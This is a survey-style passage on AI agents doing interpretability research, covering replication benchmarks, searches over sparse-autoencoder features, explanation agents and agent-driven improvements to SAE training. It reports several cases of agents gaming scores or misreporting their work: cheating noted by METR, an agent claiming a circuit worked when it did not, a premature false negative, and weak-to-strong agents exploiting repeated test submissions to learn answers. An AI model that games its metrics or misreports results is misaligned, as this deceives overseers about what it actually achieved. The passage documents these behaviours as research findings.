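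An agent that can see its score can look for ways to raise it without doing the task. When it measured the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (its task horizon), METR detected so much cheating that it didn't consider the result robust.

### Saturation, and what replaced the older tests

A benchmark becomes less useful once the best models all score close to the maximum. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and perform close to the highest level achievable in practice. If the top models are bunched together well below that level, the coalition calls this stagnation. It examined 60 language model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

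CORE-Bench, which is similar to PaperBench but easier, is clearly saturated. The agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the output. The best agent completed about 21.5% of the hardest tasks in September 2024, and Clark reports 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

Much of the last part of that rise came from a different scaffold and corrected grading rather than a better model. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on many benchmarks, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42.22% for the same model with CORE-Agent, an older scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's developers that the model did far better with the scaffold Claude Code, especially after a few grading errors were corrected. The developers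 spent three days confirming this. The model could already do most of the tasks, so a low score on any of these benchmarks, including PaperBench's original results, may understate what an agent can do.

OpenAI last published a PaperBench comparison relevant to current models in December 2025, in its system card for GPT-5.2. It used 10 of the benchmark's 20 papers, chosen because they need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's best model on the test. By July 2026, OpenAI's self-improvement tests no longer included PaperBench. They now consist of NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, a test of writing fast low-level code, and a test of debugging, and they don't include RE-Bench either.

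OpenAI hasn't said that PaperBench is saturated. It says that it wanted more realistic end-to-end tasks, that another test, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated, and that a third, OPQA, contained problems nobody could have solved under the test conditions. A one-point gap between two models could mean that the benchmark is saturated or that the models have stopped improving. The highest achievable PaperBench score is also unclear. Starace and colleagues wouldn't expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because such code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

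Newer results show that agents have become much better at this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. In a separate test by the nonprofit SecureBio, agents had to rebuild AI models for biology from published papers, a task similar to PaperBench's. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's percentages measure how well the rebuilt models work, so they can't be compared with PaperBench's rubric scores. But an agent that reaches most of the published performance has done more than write plausible code, which was nearly all that agents managed in early 2025.

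### Which decisions are left to the agent

In a research project, someone has to choose the question, the concepts used to answer it, the measure of success and when to stop. People made most of those choices in these four tests.

| Test | Question | Concepts | Measure | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | The paper's | The paper's | Fixed questions about the output | When the questions are answered |
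| PaperBench | The paper's | The paper's | A rubric the agent can't see | The agent's choice, up to a time limit |
| RE-Bench | The test designers' | The agent's choice of method | A scoring function, on most tasks | A time limit |
| Anthropic's code test | How to make given code faster | The agent's choice of method | Running time, with correctness checks | No fixed target, since faster is always better |

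The J-space, Anthropic's proposed unit for what a model can report, can serve as an example from interpretability. In a test like CORE-Bench, an agent would receive the code for the Jacobian lens, run it, and report how often swapping one concept for another changed the model's answer. In a test like PaperBench, it would receive only the paper and have to write the code for the lens itself, filling in details the paper left out. In a test like RE-Bench or Anthropic's, it would receive a working lens and a score to raise, such as the share of swaps that succeed. None of these tests would require the agent to come up with the idea that the things a model can report might form a distinct part of its activity.

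Deciding when to stop is the one item on the list that PaperBench mostly left to agents, and they did it badly. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often quit early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and told the models to take one small step at a time. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Newer models work for much longer, but on a benchmark, knowing when to stop mainly means not giving up. Researchers also have to decide when to abandon the unit of analysis they are studying.

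A perfect score on CORE-Bench would establish the easiest form of level 1 of the seven levels, running a specified experiment. PaperBench tests a much harder form of the same level, because the agent has to fill in missing details and find its own mistakes. The agent may well find a feature that the paper describes, but this result, though it resembles level 3, wouldn't show that the agent could have found the feature unaided, because it would know from the paper that the feature exists and how to look for it.

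RE-Bench and Anthropic's test go further by requiring the agent to find its own way of improving the result, which is the skill needed for level 4, improving the method that extracts a unit. The code in Anthropic's test doesn't extract units from anything, so a perfect score would make success at level 4 likely but not certain. The score also doesn't show whether the agent used a new technique or a well-known one. None of the four tests measures whether an agent can propose a mechanism, a new kind of unit or a question (levels 5 to 7).

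### Whether replication predicts originality

A test can predict an ability that it doesn't measure. Anthropic calls reproducing existing research a prerequisite for original research, and this is hard to dispute, because an agent must be able to carry out known experiments before it can test a new unit of its own. PaperBench also requires some judgment, since its weighted scoring rewards agents for working out which parts of a paper matter most.

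Clark makes the stronger argument that AI rarely advances through radical new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He says researchers usually take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. If most research is like that, an agent that can replicate anything already has most of the skills it needs. When he wrote this, Clark thought AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to in order to automate its own development.

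PaperBench offers a small test of how well one research skill predicts another. Starace and colleagues also ran a cheaper version in which agents write the code but nobody runs it. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so its code-writing scores accounted for only about 23% of the variation in its full replication scores. Writing the code and replicating the paper are parts of the same job, graded with the same rubric, and the step from replicating an idea to having one is surely larger. However, the figure comes from a single model, and models that are better at one skill may still generally be better at the other.

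Past scores are consistent with that possibility but can't confirm it. Agents improved at replication through 2024 and 2025, and in May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture by Erdős with what some regard as a real conceptual advance. But models improved at almost everything in those years, so replication scores would have risen alongside originality whether or not one depended on the other. A better test would compare models with similar general ability but different replication skill, which none of these benchmarks does.

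More recent evidence suggests that models can be better at execution than at design. In PostTrainBench Lite, GPT-5.6 Sol was better than its predecessor at preparing training data and running experiments in the time allowed, but OpenAI found that its models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and didn't reliably design a full training recipe for different models and goals. Shadow evaluations, in which agents work on the research question from an unpublished paper, have so far shown a similar gap between engineering and original research.

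Clark's argument is also weaker for interpretability than for AI development in general. Making a language model larger and fixing what breaks produces a better language model, but making a sparse autoencoder larger produces more and finer features, and some researchers moved on to weight components because they decided that features were the wrong thing to refine. A replication test can penalize that decision. Suppose an agent replicating a paper about features finds good evidence that the behavior has no feature of its own, and explains it with weight components instead. The agent has shown the fourth sign, dropping a human unit because of evidence, but it fails every leaf that requires the paper's result. An agent that forces the data to fit the paper could score higher. In one attempt to replicate a published circuit analysis, an agent claimed success with a circuit that didn't work.

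Replication scores are therefore better for ruling out originality than for establishing it, and a good score becomes less informative as more agents earn one. Suppose one agent in ten can propose useful units, and all of these agents replicate papers well. If 20% of the other agents also replicate well, a good score raises the chance that an agent can propose useful units from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. If 95% of the others replicate well, the same score raises it only to 10.5%.

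## Agents that search and describe units humans have defined

An agent that replicates a paper already has the expected result. Researchers have also given agents interpretability questions without the answers. People still choose the kind of unit, but the agent has to work out what a particular unit does (level 2 of the seven levels) or which unit represents a particular concept (level 3).

### The loop of hypothesis and experiment

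Earlier automated methods showed a language model the inputs that most activated a unit and asked it for a label. The model had one attempt and couldn't check its answer. An interpretability agent instead guesses what activates the unit, writes inputs that should activate it if the guess is right and similar ones that shouldn't, measures the activations, revises the guess, and repeats the process.

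*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to networks that process images. Its agent, MAIA, ran on the model GPT-4V and often began by searching a large collection of images for the 15 that most activated a neuron. If these showed pets in bowties, MAIA could have an image generator draw a child in a bowtie, or replace the bowtie in a photograph with a plain shirt, and see whether the neuron's activity changed.

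Nobody knows the right description of a neuron in a real network, so the researchers also built 85 artificial neurons that responded to concepts they had chosen. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Human judges who were shown the true concept preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons. The two were roughly even, but the experts described only a quarter of the neurons. People also had to steer MAIA away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from too few images. MAIA worked at level 2, because people told it which neuron to describe.

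### Searching a dictionary of 131,072 features

At level 3 the agent starts with a concept and has to find the unit. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Yuqiao Tan, Shizhu He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or job postings, and an SAE for one layer of Google's model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent had to name the one feature, out of 131,072, that best represented the concept. Ten agents each attempted all 20 tasks three times without internet access. An agent could submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time and learn either which features were most active on them or how active the candidate features it chose were.

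The researchers compared each submission with an "expert" feature listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. They used three scores. The first measures how prominent the feature is. For each text that expresses the concept, they sorted the whole dictionary by activation and noted the feature's position. If *r<sub>f</sub>* is the average position of the agent's feature and *r<sub>exp</sub>* that of the expert's, then

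$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{exp}}{r_f + r_{exp}}$$

so a feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100. The second score measures selectivity:

$$\text{Selectivity} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

AUROC is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does, with ties counting half. The controls include deliberately confusing ones, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar.

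For the third score, the researchers added the feature's direction to Gemma's activations while it answered unrelated requests, such as explaining photosynthesis. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the answers:

$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_f - \max(T_{base},\, T_{random})}{4}\right)$$

Here *T<sub>f</sub>* is the average rating with the feature, *T<sub>base</sub>* the rating without any intervention, and *T<sub>random</sub>* the rating with a random direction of the same length. The overall score is the average of the three.

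| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
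| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The top three agents' scores differ from each other by less than they vary from run to run. Kimi K3 scored 19.7 points below the expert features. About 9 points of that gap came from steering, about 9 from rank and only 2 from selectivity.

The overall score depends heavily on whether a good feature has to be prominent. In one Portuguese run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature whose average position was 643rd, while the expert's was 13th. Its rank score was therefore 100 × 26/(643 + 13), or about 4. But Sol's feature separated the Portuguese texts from the controls perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, compared with 85.0 for the expert's. Its overall score was 64, and the expert's was 95.

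Agents often designed good tests and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote a passage in Portuguese and translated it into Spanish and English. The feature it was considering activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus 5 still submitted it and scored 13.9. GLM-5.2, which was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, wrote a patient history that mentioned no symptoms. Its candidate had an activation of 70.25 on that text, and GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report.

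Opus 5 read a similar test correctly when it searched for a cat feature. One candidate reached 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83, tested twice as many features and came sixth.

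### Why selective features may not steer

A feature can be selective but poor for steering, or the reverse, because selectivity depends on what activates the feature and steering depends on how the feature affects the rest of the computation. On the real-estate task, the expert's feature separated the texts perfectly but scored only 39 on steering. The feature that three of the agents chose in seven of their nine runs had an AUROC of 0.917 and scored 90 on steering, though about a third of the resulting answers were broken or repetitive.

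Tan and colleagues describe the steering gap as a weakness in how agents validate causes. But the agents' only measuring tool returned activations, so none of them could test steering before submitting. Some of their searches found better features. Counting only the best of each agent's three runs on every task raises Grok 4.6's steering score from 31.5 to 46.0, which closes more than half of the gap with the expert features. An agent with a steering tool might have recognized those better features. But the missing tool can't fully explain the gap, because the researchers seem to have chosen most of the expert features by their activations too.

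The comparison is uneven in other ways. The researchers had already used the evaluation texts to check most of the expert features, so the expert's selectivity score of 98.9 isn't an independent result. They also kept a fixed steering strength for each expert feature, whereas they tuned the strength for each alternative on five practice prompts. Tuning should help the agents' features, but the procedure discarded any strength that produced broken text, which could have limited those features to weaker interventions. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

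These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they matter less for the finding that agents can search a very large dictionary and usually return a feature that responds to the right concept. This finding is solid evidence of level 3.

### Agents that refine explanations

Most other agents of this kind work at level 2, where they receive a feature and try to improve its description. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. One feature made no sense to the researchers until their agent described it as active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. They conclude that some features may seem uninterpretable only because earlier methods allowed a single attempt. *SAGE* (2025) also tests several explanations for each feature, because many features respond to more than one pattern.

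*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines both levels in a system called InterpAgent. Its first loop, FeatureFinder, takes groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones, and runs a statistical test on every feature to find those more active in one group. Its second loop, FeatureExplainer, writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 that shouldn't, scores competing descriptions on seven measures, and revises them up to four times. One feature's first label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised label, about informal French in that setting, predicted the feature's activations much better.

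A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each original description competed against as many as four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini did worse. Revision clearly helped with some features, but these results don't show that it usually helps.

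In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a less favorable result for agents. They started from Delphi, a widely used program that shows a language model some texts on which a feature is active and asks it to describe the pattern. By their own criteria, 19 of its first 50 explanations failed. Seven of these described the input, although the feature was about the word the model would produce next. They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and gave it tools for testing hypotheses and steering. They also asked human interpretability experts to explain the same features.

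On 27 features, Delphi averaged 83.8%, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%. The average includes a detection test, in which a language model reads the explanation and predicts which sentences activate the feature. On detection alone, Delphi scored 85.1%, the agent 80.9% and the experts 58.0%.

The experts' low score may be due more to the test than to the quality of their explanations. One of them explained a feature as active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the careful explanations were more accurate, but the scoring model couldn't handle the qualifications. They set the criteria for a good explanation themselves, so their judgment isn't independent, but the example is convincing.

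The agent rarely used the steering tool, because learning how a feature affected the output didn't raise the score. For one feature, it reworded its explanation 45 times, trying for a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the one that scored highest.

### Agreement with published explanations

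Researchers can instead check an agent's explanations against those that people have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) does this for six circuit analyses of models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of each circuit, mostly attention heads, and 20 example prompts. The agent described what each part did (level 2), and Claude then grouped the parts by function. This grouping is a step toward level 5, proposing a mechanism in existing terms.

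The agent, which averaged about 14 tool calls per part, seemed competitive with the published analyses. So did a version that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one pass. This led the researchers to ask where the right answers were coming from.

For at least one task, Claude already knew the published findings. In this task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Asked about the circuit for this task without any experiments, Claude listed individual attention heads by layer and number and described their published roles. A reader of the transcripts could easily have missed that Claude knew the circuit, because it hadn't mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. On another task, Claude didn't recall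 the paper but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. Good guesses are easier because this literature covers only a few kinds of behavior.

To see how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude remembered the answers or because it could still find the pattern despite the noise.

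The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this correctly would lose points for disagreeing with the published answer.

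They therefore propose a measure that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads from (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between heads *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> as

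$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. They then judge a grouping by its silhouette score. For a head whose average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, the score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A head at distance 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the next scores 0.75, and a head in the wrong group gets a negative score.

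On the five tasks with results, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent found some real structure, but usually less than the experts had. On one task, the best of its 15 attempts scored 0.30, against 0.16 for the experts' grouping.

The measure tests only whether an agent groups the right heads together, not whether it correctly describes what those heads do. An agent that remembered the published groups would still score well. The measure also takes the attention head, a unit humans defined, as given.

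In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers, chosen to reduce the role of memory. Each was trained to follow a known program, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agent assigned the correct one of five roles to up to 79% of the parts and identified up to 83% of the tasks, depending on the underlying model. With the stronger models, its hypotheses nearly always fitted its observations, and most failures came when it tried to test them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors.

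Agents also skipped testing when nobody required it. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, on 31 of the tasks without a set workflow. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified as many tasks as the structured agent did on the same model, so scoring only the answers wouldn't have revealed the difference in testing.

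Describing the parts is level 2. The structured agent also described how information flowed between them, which would be level 5, but Khan and colleagues didn't grade that description.

### Whether any agent rejected the dictionary

None of these agents is known to have shown the fourth sign, which is dropping a human-defined unit because of evidence, without being prompted to. SAEScientist-Bench gave them no opportunity to do so, because it required every answer to be the number of one feature. An agent that suspected Gemma had no single feature for clinical symptoms still had to submit its best candidate. A version that included some concepts without a good feature and accepted "none" as an answer would be more informative.

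InterpAgent comes closest to challenging the units humans have defined. When two or more clearly different descriptions of a feature score about equally well, it reports them all and flags the feature as polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. For one feature, the competing topics were code and equations versus medical research. This is evidence against treating that feature as a single unit, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wrote the rule that triggers the flag, and the agent didn't question the dictionary or suggest another way to divide up the activity.

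The agent in the LessWrong trial had a similar opportunity. It hypothesized that one feature was polysemantic and tested four theories about it, but then began its 45 rewordings of the explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne, rather than the agent, suggested that the features themselves might be at fault. They noticed that even the best explanations scored lower on features whose activity was spread over many different tokens, and they call this weak evidence that SAE quality is the limiting factor.

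They may be right, but *Multi-shot AutoInterp* shows that blaming the unit too soon can be a mistake, since more experiments explained some features that had seemed meaningless. The agent that found little support for the previous-token label on a Pythia head disputed the label people had given the head, but still treated the head as a unit.

In one experiment, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando went beyond SAE features and ran FeatureFinder on the individual neurons of a network trained to have very few connections. It recovered neurons that other researchers had identified by hand. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, not FeatureFinder, decided to switch from features to neurons, and FeatureFinder applied the same statistics to both.

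## Agents that improve a method against a fixed score

Agents have also tried to improve the training that produces dictionaries of features, which is level 4 of the seven levels. People still choose the kind of unit and a fixed score, a numerical measure of success set before the agent starts. The agent can then try any method that raises the score.

### A synthetic model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. Their standard model has 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To produce an activation **a**, a program decides which features are present, gives each one a strength *c*, and adds up their directions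 **d** and a constant offset **b**:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

On average, 34 features are present at once. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds of all the features belong to hierarchies, in which "golden retriever" could be present only if "dog" was, and "dog" would exclude "bird". The program also makes some features more likely to occur together. Researchers had already found that SAEs struggle with such patterns.

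Each SAE gets a dictionary of only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real models are probably also too small to hold everything. One score, F1, measures how well the learned features work as detectors. It pairs each learned feature with the true feature it most resembles and combines precision *P* (how often the true feature is present when the learned one is active) with recall *R* (how often the learned one is active when the true feature is present):

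$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a true feature is present in 100 samples. A learned feature that is active on 110 samples, including 92 of those 100, scores 0.88. One that is active on 100 samples, including about 97 of those with the true feature, scores 0.97.

The other score measures whether the learned directions **w** match the true ones. It pairs *L* learned features with *N* true ones in the best possible way and averages the absolute cosines of the angles between them:

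$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i|$$

Of the five SAE designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, the Matryoshka SAE performed best. It reconstructs each activation several times, using a larger part of its dictionary each time, so the early features learn broad, common concepts. It reached an F1 of about 0.88 and a direction match of 0.78. A simple classifier trained on the true answers, which an SAE never sees, averaged 0.974.

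### What Claude changed

In March 2026, David Chanin gave this benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6. He described the task in a text file and ran a loop that repeatedly told Claude to follow the file's instructions. In each pass, or "sprint", Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. Chanin sometimes added ideas to the file or removed them. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. The final score matched the classifier's, which Chanin hadn't thought an SAE could do.

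The direction match rose from 0.78 to 0.84. When Chanin gave a dictionary of the same size the true feature strengths to learn from, it reached only about 0.87, so Claude had achieved about two thirds of the improvement that could be expected from a dictionary of that size.

Five changes made up the final design.

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active features than the target, then gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude noticed and tried |
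| Train each inner part of the Matryoshka dictionary only on its own reconstruction and the full one | An option in Chanin's code, which he also mentioned in the task file |
| Sort features by how often they are active before dividing the dictionary into parts | Unclear |
| Give extra weight to samples with large errors (TERM loss) | Claude, adapting a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
| Correct the encoder's first guess (LISTA) | Claude, adapting a 2010 paper on sparse coding |

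LISTA impressed Chanin most. An ordinary SAE computes the strengths of its features in a single pass. An older technique called ISTA starts with a rough guess and repeatedly corrects it. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, the 2010 paper that Claude found, trains a neural network to get a similar result in fewer steps, and this learned version is LISTA. Claude turned it into an SAE encoder that works as follows:

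1. Encode the activation **x** as usual and keep the strongest features, which gives the strengths **f**⁽⁰⁾.
2. Decode them into a reconstruction **x̂**⁽⁰⁾ and subtract it from **x** to find what the first guess missed.
3. Pass this error through the same encoder weights, multiply the result by η = 0.3, and add it to the first strengths.
4. Keep the strongest features again.

In symbols, with "top" standing for the selection of the strongest features,

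$$\mathbf{f}^{(1)} = \mathrm{top}\left(\mathbf{f}^{(0)} + \eta\,\mathbf{W}^{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(0)})\right)$$

For example, the Portuguese text about a bridge had an activation of (1, 1.73). The simple SAE found the right two features but gave each a strength of 1 instead of 2, so its reconstruction was (0.5, 0.87) and the error was also (0.5, 0.87). Passing this error through the encoder gives 0.5 for "bridge", 0.5 for "Portuguese" and −1 for "recipe". When these values are multiplied by 0.3 and added to the original strengths, the two correct features rise to 1.15 and "recipe" stays inactive. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.72, and further corrections would bring both strengths closer to 2.

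In the trial, however, a single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with separate encoder weights for each step, the SAE explained more of the variance but its features no longer matched the true ones. The dictionary in the example is already correct. A real SAE learns its dictionary at the same time, so the extra steps can let it fit the activations with the wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar pattern in matching pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time. As the features were packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance while their F1 and direction match got worse.

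Chanin had never heard of LISTA, but he thought it would be an obvious idea to try for someone who knew both SAEs and the older literature. Another researcher pointed out that people working on SAEs had already discussed such algorithms in 2024, and that his group had considered replacing the encoder with one. Claude still had to work out how to learn the dictionary and the encoder together, which the 2010 method did not do. This is a good example of level 4, because the new encoder finds features more accurately but they are the same kind of unit as before.

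### Real improvements and lucky ones

Claude also drew conclusions too quickly. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from testing an idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A false negative like this is easy to miss because it leaves the score unchanged, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. Claude also kept building on the first ideas that worked, and Chanin had to push it to try very different ones.

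Two weeks earlier, another researcher had run a team of Claude agents on the same benchmark and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. It calculates how much the reconstruction depends on each active feature and removes those that contribute too little. This score is higher than the classifier's 0.974, so the classifier had not reached the limit of what was possible. Two sets of agents also beat the best human design in different ways within days, which suggests that easy gains remained.

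It isn't clear whether any of this helps with real language models. Chanin tried to find out with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs trained on language models, but its scores are noisy and often conflict. Properly testing one change can cost more than $1,000 in compute. LISTA seemed to break with η = 0.3, and with smaller values of η Chanin couldn't tell its effect from noise. He thinks sorting features by frequency is almost certainly an improvement but hasn't shown it. The leave-one-out method hasn't been tested on SAEBench.

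The researcher who pointed out the earlier work on these algorithms also objected that many gains from automated research are probably noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people can. If 2,500 designs are equally good and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 3.5 points too high.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs, starting from a standard probe that takes a weighted average over the tokens in a prompt. Error fell steeply early in the run, but the researchers attributed much of this to "climbing randomness", since some random seeds happened to suit the score. On separate test data, the chosen designs improved less than the search had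 suggested.

Some of the improvement was real. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best one. Its final design was about as good as the researchers' own best, which did better in 51% of resampled comparisons. AlphaEvolve also arrived at a version of MultiMax, which the researchers had developed themselves. A MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so a long prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. This is weak evidence of the second sign (recovering a withheld human idea), because taking a maximum is a common technique in text classification. Late in the run, comments in the programs used original names such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

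The rise from 0.88 to 0.97 in Chanin's experiment is far too large to be luck, though some of the smaller steps might be. When he and Garriga-Alonso trained each design with five different seeds, the scores of most designs barely changed. Claude may have adapted the SAE to this particular synthetic model, which would be a more serious problem. Chanin suspects that it did, and planned to test the design on a range of models with different properties.

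### Agents that train a strong model with a weak teacher

Agents can also invent training methods outside interpretability. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model labels the training data, often wrongly, and the agents have to use those labels to train a larger model as well as possible. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

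$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{weak}}{A_{strong} - A_{weak}}$$

*A* is the trained model's accuracy, *A<sub>weak</sub>* is the small teacher's accuracy, and *A<sub>strong</sub>* is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If *A<sub>weak</sub>* is 60% and *A<sub>strong</sub>* is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means an accuracy of about 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means about 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23 on the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the comparison favors the agents because the two people were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones,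 and the agents received their code.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem, both models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, improved more slowly and finished with lower scores. During development, the team also tried giving agents detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance, which worked much worse. Broad human guidance therefore helped, mainly by getting the agents to try different approaches. Anthropic later called setting directions the only meaningful role people had played.

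Some of the agents' methods used the larger model's internal activity. One, which reached 0.93, looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. This was an inventive use of a familiar kind of unit.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but not on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of asking the larger model to choose between answers, and they suspect that this didn't draw a strong enough signal from it. A method that does very well on small models and one dataset may depend on details of both.

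The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. They also changed one test answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten for the entire project.

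### When human ideas added nothing

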